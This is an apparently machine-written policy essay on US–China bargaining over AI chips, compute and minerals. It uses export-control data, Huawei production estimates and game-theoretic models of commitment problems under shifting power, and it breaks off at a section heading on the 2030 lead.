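# Bargaining over wasting advantages as the US–China balance in AI shifts

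## The AI assets each country holds and what makes an advantage wasting

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and each depends on things the other controls. American companies design the best chips for training and running AI models. China generates far more electricity, builds more of the devices that AI will run on, and refines most of the metals that go into them. Each government restricts what the other country can buy, and the two have begun to bargain over those restrictions. Timing matters because a lead that is valuable today may be worth much less in three years.

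The American government faced that problem over chips in November 2026. Days before President Donald Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting American chips in data centers outside China, a practice older rules had allowed. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls (rules that ban sales abroad or require a license for them) were still in dispute after the meeting.

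Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note *Recursive Self-Denial* compares two courses the US could now take. In one, Trump trades chip access, and Chinese firms rent American computing power through large American cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the controls against both smuggling and renting. Rhodium measured the American lead as the ratio of the computing power installed in the US to all the computing power Chinese firms can use. If Trump trades, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 if Chinese chip production goes badly or 3 if it goes well. If the US enforces the controls, the ratio reaches 12 in 2027, and by 2030 it is 17 if Chinese production goes badly or 5 if it goes well.

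These are scenarios, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. If Chinese production goes badly, trading cuts the US lead in 2030 from 17 times to 5. If it goes well, trading cuts the lead only from 5 times to 3, and the lead shrinks after 2027 whatever the US does. Fair terms for chip access today therefore depend on how Chinese factories will perform in 2030, which neither government knows.

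### Wasting advantages, outside options and offsets

A **wasting advantage** is a lead that its holder expects to shrink, so it would provide less bargaining power later than it does today. The phrase comes from the Cold War, when American officials worried about their nuclear lead in similar words.

Analysts disagree on whether the American chip lead is a wasting advantage. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration*, a commentary on Trump's 2025 meeting with Xi in Busan, South Korea, describes the US as negotiating from "eroding strength." Anthropic, the American AI company, sees "a position of great strength" and thinks the main task is to avoid squandering it. Part of the disagreement is about what shrinks the lead. If it shrinks only when its holder sells it, the holder can wait and sell later without losing anything, but if the rival is building factories, the lead shrinks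 while the holder waits. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chip designer Nvidia, is among those who argue that tighter export controls would push China toward self-reliance faster. If so, guarding the lead would also shrink it.

A government's **outside option** is what it can secure without a deal. The US can keep racing and keep denying China chips. China can keep building its own chips and withhold minerals. Neither has a reason to sign a deal that is worse than its outside option, so a deal needs some **bargaining surplus**, meaning value that the two sides could not get separately. A threat works by making the other side's outside option worse. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will refuse any agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently second, and that the US should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to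 get a mutual slowdown.

An **offset** is one side's advantage in one area, counted in a deal as balancing the other side's advantage in another. For example, American chips might offset Chinese rare earths (a group of metals used in magnets and electronics). Offsets are attractive because the two countries are strong in different things, but fragile because the two leads may shrink at different speeds. If one side can expect to become strong enough to profit from breaking the deal, the other may refuse to sign it, which theorists call a commitment problem.

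### What an AI chip is

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, divides it into two core components, a logic die that does the arithmetic and memory that holds the data and feeds it to the logic die.

How much arithmetic a logic die can do depends heavily on the *process node*, the generation of manufacturing technology, which determines how densely a factory can pack transistors. Engineers name nodes in nanometers (nm), and smaller numbers mean denser chips. The best process that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses in mass production is 7 nm, with about 113 million transistors per square millimeter. The 3 nm process of its Taiwanese rival TSMC reaches about 224 million. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, out of China.

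A manufacturer stuck on an older node can make larger dies instead, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect because defects occur at a roughly even rate across a wafer. In Epoch's illustration, a factory that gets 70 percent working dies at smartphone-chip size would get only about 12 percent at 800 square millimeters, near the practical maximum. Designers can also put several smaller dies in one package or connect thousands of weaker chips, and the Chinese company Huawei does both.

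Leading AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacks of ordinary memory dies. Thousands of tiny wires connect the stacks to the logic die beside them. Without that connection, the arithmetic units would sit idle, waiting for data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron supply nearly all HBM. The US bans its sale to China, and Epoch considers it currently the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

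### Adding different chips together

Analysts convert chip counts to *H100-equivalents* because one chip can do several times the work of another. The unit is named after Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure (1,979 trillion), then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second, so two of them count as roughly one H100.

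H100-equivalents compare chips by their specifications on paper. They leave out memory, the links between chips, and software, where Nvidia is well ahead of Huawei. These omissions can make a chip look weaker than it is. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power, to stay within American rules, but with a lot of memory bandwidth. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, yet it is arguably better at inference (running a finished model for users), according to an estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. A negotiator who set limits in H100-equivalents alone would undervalue H20s.

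### Who leads in what

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) grades eight layers of AI technology. China is dominant in critical raw materials and in connected devices such as phones, drones and industrial robots, and it leads in energy. The US and its partners are dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. The two sides are level on AI models.

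The American chip lead depends on Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory, and Dutch and Japanese machine tools, so the US cannot trade or withhold all of it alone. China's coal plants and metal refineries, by contrast, are mostly its own. Goujon and colleagues think China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency in every layer of the AI stack.

The leads also depend on each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) defines *compute* as the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models, which takes chips, data centers and electricity together. China has more than enough electricity for its AI data centers but too few chips. Chinese chips also need more electricity for the same work, which uses up part of the surplus. China's lead in electricity therefore becomes more valuable as its chip shortage eases. If the US sells chips to China,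 it gives up some of its own lead and makes China's lead in electricity more valuable.

### Yearly production and the installed stock

Two figures for the American lead can differ widely and both be right if one measures the chips that arrive in a year (a flow) and the other measures the chips already in place (a stock).

Suppose the leading country has 200 chips installed and makes 100 more this year, while the follower has 20 installed and makes 50. The leader is ahead 2 to 1 in production, but at the end of the year the stocks are 300 and 70, a lead of more than 4 to 1. If both make the same number next year, the stocks become 400 and 120, and the lead falls to 3.3 to 1, gradually approaching the 2 to 1 ratio in production.

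A country that lost its lead in producing AI chips would lose its lead in the total stock of chips fairly soon afterward. Production has grown so fast that, according to Epoch AI, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all the computing power ever sold. The stock still matters in the meantime because it limits what a country can train this year, and an agreement to freeze everything today would lock in each country's current stock.

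Chinese firms also have access to much more compute than Chinese-made chips provide. ChinaTalk estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-made chips accounted for less than a third of it. Legal imports and smuggling each supplied around 450,000, and the largest part, about a million, was compute that Chinese firms rented abroad. The November 2026 rule targets this rented compute, which is the easiest part for the US to take away and therefore the easiest to offer in a deal.

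Published ratios of US to Chinese computing power can measure different things. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that the US would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if the US allowed no exports and nobody smuggled. Rhodium estimated that the US advantage would peak at 7 times in 2027, if Trump trades. The gap between these figures does not by itself show that the US lead is collapsing, because IFP counted one year's new chips under a complete ban, while Rhodium counted all the computing power Chinese firms can use, including what they rent.

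### Ratios and differences

A lead can also shrink and grow at the same time. Take two countries whose compute grows over three years:

| | Leader | Follower | Ratio gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| In three years | 100 | 20 | 5 | 80 |

The *ratio gap* (the leader's quantity divided by the follower's) has halved, while the *absolute gap* (the leader's quantity minus the follower's) has grown to almost nine times its original size. People will cite the ratio gap to show that the lead is wasting and the absolute gap to show the opposite.

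Whether the ratio or the absolute gap matters depends on what the compute is for. In Gan's model of AI research, a country must quadruple its research compute to double its pace, so the ratio matters and the absolute gap of 80 plays no part. If both countries' models are equally capable, the leader in the table would do research about 3.2 times as fast as the follower today and about 2.2 times as fast in three years.

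When a capability takes a fixed amount of compute to develop, the value of a lead depends on that amount. If a dangerous capability takes 15 units, neither country can reach it today and both can in three years, so the leader's extra 80 units do not stop the follower from developing it. If it takes 50, only the leader will be able to. Where compute serves customers or runs AI agents, the extra 80 units let the leader do 80 units more work.

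Another way to measure the same lead is in time. If the leader's compute grows steadily, tenfold every three years, the follower now has as much compute as the leader had three years ago. Three years from now, the follower will have 20 units, an amount the leader will have reached about two years earlier. The lead will have shrunk from three years to about two, while the absolute gap in compute will have grown.

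Rhodium's multiples are also ratios. If the American lead fell from 7 times to 3 times, the absolute difference in compute would still widen as long as the American stock grew by more than about 30 percent over those years.

### What a deal could cover

The US and China have reached only limited agreements on AI so far. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Researchers and policy writers have proposed much more.

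**Limits on compute or training.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would cap the size of training runs and allow only techniques on an approved list. Because TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, the draft also has to cover Taiwan, which it proposes should declare itself bound without signing. If two countries stop training stronger models but keep buying chips, their compute keeps growing, and Gan points out that a country that then cheats has more compute to use.

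**Access to chips.** The US could license finished chips, rented compute, HBM, chipmaking machines, or the spare parts and servicing those machines need. Quantity matters as much as quality. IFP estimated that approving sales to China of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's then-newest generation of chips, would cut the American advantage in new compute for 2026 from 31 times to less than 4 times. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a middle course in which the US would tie the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself and aim to hold the American advantage at a fixed level.

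China could guarantee export licenses for rare earths, which go into the magnets in robots and chipmaking tools, or for germanium, which goes into the optical fiber that connects AI data centers. A magnet factory needs a steady supply of metal, while an AI chip sold in 2027 keeps working for several years even if the deal collapses. If the two countries exchanged minerals for chips, China could stop its mineral exports at any point, and the US could not get its chips back.

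**Inspection.** Some of the limits above would mean little unless each side could check the other. Under Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan analyzes, each country would declare its compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and train models only in audited clusters. Besides costing money, inspection can expose military or commercial secrets.

Suppose negotiators agree to exchange American chip licenses for Chinese mineral licenses for five years. To judge the deal, each government has to know whether the American lead in chips and the Chinese lead in minerals are shrinking, and by which measure. It also has to know whether it would get better terms by signing now or by waiting. Both governments have to ask whether a deal that is fair at signing will still be fair in the fourth year, when one lead may have halved and the other may not have changed.

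## What bargaining theory says when power is shifting

Political scientists have studied bargaining under shifting power for decades, mostly to explain wars. Wars are destructive, so two governments that see one coming should be able to find a deal that both prefer. One reason they may fail is the commitment problem that arises when power is shifting from one side to the other. The models behind this argument are simple enough to work through by hand, and they can be used to calculate how much a wasting advantage is worth.

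### Preventive war as a commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the usual explanation of preventive war is incomplete. In that explanation, a declining country attacks a rising one because it expects the rising one to attack later. But the rising country does not want a war while it is weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and more later. A complete explanation also has to show why those offers fail to prevent war.

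In each period of the model, a rising country A and a declining country B divide something worth 1. A announces the division, and B either accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ in every later period. The winner decides the division from then on. Both countries value next period's benefits at a fraction δ (the *discount factor*) of today's, and a war reduces B's payoff by a one-time amount c.

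From the second period on, A is strong and demands as much as B will put up with. B can see this coming. The most A can do beforehand is to hand B the whole of the first period's benefits, and B attacks anyway if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

B attacks when its coming loss of power is large compared with its cost of war. Suppose δ is 0.9, war costs B 1, and A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7. B can expect 6 from attacking now and at most 2.8 from not attacking.

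In Fearon's words, B "fears the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger. It does not expect A to attack. The model gives both countries full information, so B has no doubts about A's strength or intentions. Inspectors could not make this deal work, because they would only tell B what it already knows. Inspection helps with the article's other main cause of war, which is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve and gain by misrepresenting it.

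Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where a more aggressive Russian policy threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have had a strong incentive to break that promise, so there was no point in proposing it. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growth caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

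### The smallest offer the declining side accepts

Robert Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, used a similar model to work out what the rising side has to pay. Two players divide a flow of benefits, one "pie" per period. They can commit to a division of today's pie but not of any later one. The rising player makes every offer, and the declining player accepts or fights. Four quantities matter:

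- p(t) is the declining player's chance of prevailing if it fights now, and p(t+1) is its chance if it fights next period.
- V is the present value of all the future pies, leaving out today's.
- s is the share of V that survives a conflict. A conflict also destroys the whole of today's pie.
- δ is the discount factor, as before.

If the declining player fights today, it wins sV with probability p(t), so fighting is worth p(t)sV. If it accepts an offer x today and fights next period instead, it gets x now plus a later fight worth δp(t+1)sV today. The smallest offer it accepts makes the two equal:

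p(t)sV = x + δp(t+1)sV

x = sV[p(t) − δp(t+1)]

We can assume a fight next period, even though the players are trying to avoid one, because the rising player makes all the offers and never gives more than it must. Peace next period will therefore be worth exactly as much to the declining player as a fight.

Suppose each pie is worth 1 and δ is 0.9, so V is 9. Suppose also that 80 percent of the future benefits survive a conflict, so sV is 7.2. If the declining player's chance of prevailing stayed at 0.70, it would accept about 0.50 of today's pie. If its chance is about to fall to 0.65, it needs 7.2 × (0.70 − 0.9 × 0.65), or about 0.83. The rising player can offer up to the whole pie, so a deal exists.

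If the chance is about to fall to 0.50, the smallest acceptable offer is 7.2 × (0.70 − 0.45), or 1.8. The rising player has only 1 to give, so no deal exists. In this example, a deal is possible only if the chance falls no lower than about 0.62, so a loss of eight percentage points in one period is enough to end the peace.

Fighting leaves both players worse off than a lasting deal would. Out of a total of 10, it is worth 5.04 to the declining player and 2.16 to the rising one. If the rising player could commit to handing over 0.55 of every pie forever, the declining player would get 5.5 and the rising player 4.5. But once the declining player's chance of winning has fallen to 0.50, an offer of 0.36 per period is enough to stop it from fighting, and the rising player would cut its offer to that level. The declining player knows this, so it fights while its chance is still 0.70.

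The rising player has too little to hand over today. Powell points out that access to capital markets or third-party aid would ease this shortage. A rising player that could borrow against its future gains might hand over the 1.8 at once.

### The general condition

The formula depends on the rule that the rising player makes every offer. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) gives a condition that covers any bargaining procedure in which each player can turn to its outside option in every period. Bargaining must fail if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. The shift is the value of the rising player's outside option next period, discounted to today, minus its value now. The surplus is the total to be divided minus the sum of what each player could secure alone. Here the total is 10 and the outside options add up to 7.2, so the surplus is 2.8.

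| Declining player's chance next period (now 0.70) | Smallest offer it accepts today | Shift in power | Bargaining surplus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 2.8 | A deal exists |
| 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.08 | 2.8 | No deal if the rising player makes every offer |
| 0.20 | 3.74 | 3.02 | 2.8 | No deal under any procedure |

In the middle row, the fall to 0.50 prevents a deal when the rising player sets all the later terms, even though the shift is much smaller than the surplus. If the declining player could keep some control over those terms, the rising player could credibly leave it as much as today's pie plus all future value beyond the rising player's outside option, about 6.8 in total. Fighting is worth 5.04 to the declining player, so a deal is possible. A government with a shrinking lead therefore has reason to care about who will draft the next agreement as well as what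 is in this one.

Powell doubted that shifts this large happen often. A country that suffers an economic shock can limit its loss of power by spending a larger share of its remaining resources on arms. Powell's 2004 article also cites an earlier judgment that uneven economic growth shifts military power too slowly to cause war in this way. The models are also too general to fit to real data in any serious way.

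The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics. Rui de Figueiredo studied when states adopt the line-item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a budget. Fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose it when they were politically weak and expected to lose the legislature. They accepted some loss to lock in a policy while they had power. This is the mechanism in the model, but an election can transfer power overnight, and power rarely shifts that fast between countries.

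### Who gains from an early deal

In these models, the declining side gains from signing early only if the deal still binds after power has shifted. A deal that binds for one period gets it only that period's payment. The rising side likes early deals because they give it time to grow stronger, and it gives up little by making promises about the distant future, since it expects to revise them.

The declining side should therefore want the other side's concessions up front, in a form that cannot be taken back. In a trade of American chips for Chinese minerals, the US would deliver the chips first and receive the minerals later. If the chip lead is the wasting advantage, the model implies that the US should demand more in return for going first.

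The declining side has a commitment problem too. Fearon observes that if B could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no reason to fight in the first period. For chips, that would mean an American promise to cut off supplies again if China raised its demands, one that a later administration could not quietly drop. The threat would be hardest to believe after China had learned to do without the supplies.

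A long future can make agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, splits cooperation into two phases. Governments first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then each has to keep to it when it could gain by cheating. The longer they expect to deal with each other, the more they have to lose by cheating, so enforcement gets easier. But a long-lasting deal is also worth more haggling over, so each side may hold out for better terms and delay agreement. The usual advice to make agreements last as long as possible ignores this delay, which is worse for a side whose lead is shrinking.

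### Conceding the advantage itself

So far the shift in power has come from outside the deal, but when the US sells chips to China, the sale itself shifts power, because China gains compute that strengthens its outside option in the next negotiation. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studied this problem with territory, which has value of its own and also supplies soldiers and factories for the next dispute.

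In the model, war never happens as long as a small transfer changes the odds of winning only a little. In each round, the rising side takes a slice just small enough that the weaker side would rather give it up than fight, even though each concession leads to another. Thomas Schelling called this "salami tactics."

If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, the declining side gives up c(1 − δ)² of it each round, where c is that side's cost of war and δ is the discount factor. With c equal to 1 and δ equal to 0.9, that is 1 percent of the total territory per round. The declining side eventually loses all its territory without a war.

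Where the slicing stops depends on how strongly the odds of winning respond to territory. If the response is weak, a side that gives up land loses power slowly, and the two sides settle at a roughly equal division from almost any starting point. If it is strong, the side that starts ahead takes nearly everything. For AI, the comparable question is how strongly bargaining power responds to compute. The response looks weak in Gan's model, where the pace of research grows more slowly than compute. But a country that does research faster keeps pulling ahead, so the response could be much stronger over several years.

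War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in power, as when one side gains a mountain pass. In Powell, *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the jump has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of the benefits. If that share is 20 percent, the declining side's chance of winning has to drop by at least 0.25 in a single step before war is certain. Finland feared the effects of a small concession in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny Finnish islands near Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

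Chip-related exports can come in thin or thick slices. A license for a fixed number of chips is a thin slice, and approval of a whole chip model, such as the B30A, is a thicker one. Chipmaking machines may be the thickest, because a machine that lets a Chinese factory print finer patterns keeps raising its output for years. If the bargaining model is right, the US could sell small lots of finished chips without disaster but should be much more careful about selling the machines.

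Governments can also bargain over power directly. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models two countries that divide both a territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. In the model, a peaceful deal always exists, no matter how fast power would otherwise shift, because the rising country can give up enough of its future strength to make its promises believable. Examples include naval limits such as those in the Washington treaty of 1922. An AI agreement that capped each country's compute would apply the same idea.

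Chadefaux's exceptions fit the US and China fairly well. The method fails if the source of power is also the source of wealth, since a country may refuse to slow its economy to reassure a rival. AI chips run commercial services as well as military research, so a cap on them would cost both countries income. The method can also fail if the rising side is less patient than the declining one and will not make large payments now for later gains. Chadefaux guesses that autocracies are more patient, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the riskiest pair, but acknowledges that nobody can observe patience directly. If he is right, the shift in chips, where China may be rising, is safer than a shift in minerals, where the US and its partners may be rising.

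### Shifts that governments choose, slow down or stretch out

A country often grows stronger because its government chose to invest in new capabilities, a case Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If a rival can see the investment, peace holds because the threat of a preventive attack deters the government from investing. If the investment can be hidden, the government may try to finish it before the rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion, sometimes against a country that is building nothing. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

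Inspection matters much more here than in Fearon's 1995 model. Chip factories and large data centers are hard to hide, so governments can respond to them. Smuggled chips and better training methods are easier to hide, and suspicion about them could end a deal even if neither side was cheating. Deterrence of this kind also requires a penalty that the other side has not yet suffered. If the US already denies China everything it can, China loses nothing more by building its own chip industry.

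Daniel McCormack and Henry Pascoe argue in *Sanctions and Preventive War* (2017) that sanctions can make a peaceful bargain possible by slowing a rival's rise when the declining side would otherwise attack. In the worked example, if sanctions hold the fall from 0.70 at 0.65 instead of 0.50, the smallest acceptable offer drops from 1.8 to 0.83 and a deal becomes possible. On this view, export controls and negotiation support each other, even if the controls never force a concession.

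China will want relief from the chip controls as part of any deal, but lifting them would bring back the fast decline that made a deal impossible. If Huang is right that the controls speed up China's own chip production, they could increase the concessions needed for a deal instead of reducing them. The theory can't be used to determine whether he is right, because it takes the effect of sanctions on the rival's growth as given.

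Many models of preventive war require a shift in power that is both large and fast. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) describes a rapid shift as one that leaves no time to negotiate before the advantage has moved. If the two sides can adjust their terms as power shifts, the rising side extracts small concessions and no war follows. This looks like a reason for optimism about the US and China, because the chip balance moves over years and the two governments talk often.

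Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) argues that slow shifts can also cause war if they add up. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.90 to 0.10 in three equal steps. No single step is worth more than the surplus of 2.8, so the one-period test does not predict war. But even if the declining side kept the whole pie in every period until the fall was complete, the rising side could then secure 6.48, worth about 4.7 today. The declining side would therefore get at most 5.3 from peace, less than the 6.48 it can get by fighting at once.

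If the same fall took twenty periods, the declining side would never need more than about 0.91 of a pie to stay at peace, so a deal would exist in every period. Gradual change helps only if each period's benefits can cover that period's loss. An advantage that halves in three years may shrink too fast for a deal, even if no single year's loss looks alarming.

### A laboratory test

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley tested Fearon's 1995 model on students, who played in anonymous pairs. One player proposed how to divide a prize worth 1, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. After a rejection, both players lost 0.2, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize for every remaining round. Both players knew that the proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in all later rounds.

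Tingley varied only the chance that the pair would play another round, which was 0.3 for one group of 36 students and 0.7 for another group of 36. This chance is the discount factor in the model. The model predicts that the responder will accept a first offer of 0.73 when the chance is 0.3, but will reject every first offer when it is 0.7, because there are then too many rounds ahead in which the proposer will be strong.

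After some practice, the students rejected 51 percent of first offers when the future was short and 63 percent when it was long. The difference was in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce one that large about 8 percent of the time. It was clearer among offers of at least half the prize (45 percent against 61 percent) and clearest among offers of 0.7 or more. Tingley reports that an experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, which used a different model, also found that a longer future led to more conflict.

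The experiment supports the direction of the theory better than its exact predictions. The model predicted no rejections in the short-future group, but responders rejected half the offers there. One reason is that proposers offered 0.63 on average, less than the 0.73 the model required, even though a deal was possible. Students playing for about $20 are very different from governments, but a real negotiation could fail in the same way.

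### How well the models fit chips and minerals

In most of these models the outside option is war, which settles the matter for good. In the US–China AI case it is mostly to keep racing or denying supplies. The theory allows for this up to a point, since Powell counts strikes, lawsuits and economic sanctions among the costly uses of power that the general condition covers. The declining side's "chance of prevailing" then becomes the share of future benefits that it can secure by racing or denial.

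The harder question is whether racing produces a lasting advantage. In the model, a country that wins a war keeps the prize, but a country that tightens export controls has to keep enforcing them, and its lead may shrink anyway. If the advantage doesn't last, a country gains less by breaking off talks early, and the pressure toward conflict is weaker than in the worked example. The pressure is as strong as in the example if a lead in compute could be turned into a permanent advantage, such as AI so capable that the rival never catches up. People who think this is likely have reason to apply the models with little adjustment.

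Even wars are often less decisive than the models assume. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended without total victory for one side. In their model, where fighting is a series of battles with talks in between, both sides can end up worse off than if one had conceded the prize at the start. A long contest of controls and counter-controls could likewise leave both countries worse off than an early concession by one of them.

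Racing may also destroy less than war, which would make deals harder to reach. Suppose a conflict destroyed only 5 percent of the future benefits instead of 20 percent. The surplus would fall from 2.8 to 1.45, and the smallest acceptable offer for the fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would rise from 0.83 to 0.98, almost the whole pie. Deals would be easier to reach if the two governments believed an AI race could be disastrous for both of them. If they expected it to destroy 60 percent of the future benefits, the smallest acceptable offer would be 0.9 even for the fall to 0.50, and a deal would exist. How dangerous each government thinks the race is may therefore matter as much as how fast the leads are shrinking.

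The expense of staying ahead also affects whether countries settle. President Dwight Eisenhower worried in 1953 that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union went on indefinitely, it could "drive us to war." Powell treats this as a separate mechanism, in which a country attacks because keeping the peace costs too much. When the alternative to a deal is continuing the race, that expense is instead a reason to settle.

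Both countries may hold wasting advantages at once. The models have only one balance of power, but they can largely accommodate this because what matters is the overall position. Suppose that the shrinking chip lead alone would take the US from 0.70 to 0.50, and that China's shrinking minerals lead gives back 0.15. The US then falls only to 0.65, and a deal exists again. Such an offset can keep a deal possible if the two leads shrink at about the same speed. If the minerals lead goes first, China becomes the declining side for a while and has its own reason to distrust a long agreement.

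Nobody knows how to turn a lead in compute into one of these probabilities. If the American advantage fell from 7 times to 3 times, bargaining power might change a little or a lot, depending on what the compute does. The worked numbers therefore illustrate how the parts of the problem relate to each other and are not estimates.

The models also assume that both sides agree about where power is heading, but Americans disagree about that among themselves. Suppose the US is at 0.70 today. An administration that expects the US to fall to 0.50 would want 1.8 from China, which is more than China can give. One that expects it to rise to 0.75 would accept 0.18, because it could get more later. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the forecast.

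## Measurements of the American chip lead, 2025 to 2030

Most forecasts of the American chip lead compare Nvidia with Huawei, since each company makes most of its own country's AI computing power. All of them put Nvidia far ahead. They differ on whether its lead is shrinking, and a single study can contain figures that support either view.

### Estimating Huawei's output from its memory

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers studied Huawei's production and plans in 2026. They started with memory, because Huawei's memory supply roughly determines how many chips it can finish. They listed Huawei's memory sources for 2026 and worked out how many chips each could supply.

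| Source of memory | Chip | Huawei's output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese-made | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report. The smuggled amounts are the weakest part of the estimate. The researchers inferred them from sudden jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and they call the result speculative.

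Huawei's 950PR and 950DT share a logic die. Huawei designed the PR for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the DT, which is meant for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer piece by piece and repeatedly rereads its weights from memory.

An Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, and a 910C about three quarters as much, so Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will ship an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth almost four H100s each on average, or 23 million H100-equivalents in total. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, with about a seventh of the computing power on average, so its output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's. It reaches 6 percent at the most favorable end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.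 The gap is about 26 to 1 as a ratio and about 22 million H100-equivalents in absolute terms.

### The trend on Chinese-made memory

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, so it also estimated what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM.

The estimate for Huawei uses a forecast by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, of how many wafers CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The forecast is 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei is assumed to get 75 percent of the output in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. The estimate adds a small amount from another manufacturer, XMC, and allows five months for a wafer to become part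 of a finished chip. A similar calculation for Nvidia assumes that it gets 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in 2027 and 2028.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, counting only Chinese-made HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth produced | 71 times | 32 times |
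| Absolute gap in compute (H100-equivalents) | about 23 million | about 100 million |

The lead in total compute is the lead in memory multiplied by the lead in compute per gigabyte. It falls from about 200 times (73 × 2.7) to about 100 times (11 × 9) over these two years. China closes most of the gap in memory, but the lead in compute only halves, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster than Huawei's. The absolute gap in compute more than quadruples, because Nvidia's output grows to nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year while Huawei's reaches about 1 million.

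The estimate of a 26-fold Nvidia lead in 2026 includes Huawei chips with memory from any source, while the estimate of a 100-fold lead in 2028 includes only those with Chinese HBM. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that Nvidia is pulling away quickly. To hold the ratio at 26 in 2028, Huawei would have to make nearly 4 million H100-equivalents, about 3 million of them with smuggled HBM or some other kind of memory.

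The halving of the ratio also depends on leaving out the 950PR. CXMT probably supplies that chip's slower memory too, and if the 750,000 PRs count as Chinese-made, Huawei's all-Chinese output in 2026 rises from about 0.12 million H100-equivalents to about 0.5 million. Nvidia's lead would then be under 50 times in 2026, and would grow by 2028 to roughly 70 times if Huawei kept making the same number of PR-type chips, or 100 times if it stopped. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips with slower memory, though a shortage could change that. These figures alone are therefore not good evidence that the American lead in yearly production will shrink before 2028.

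### The lead in 2030

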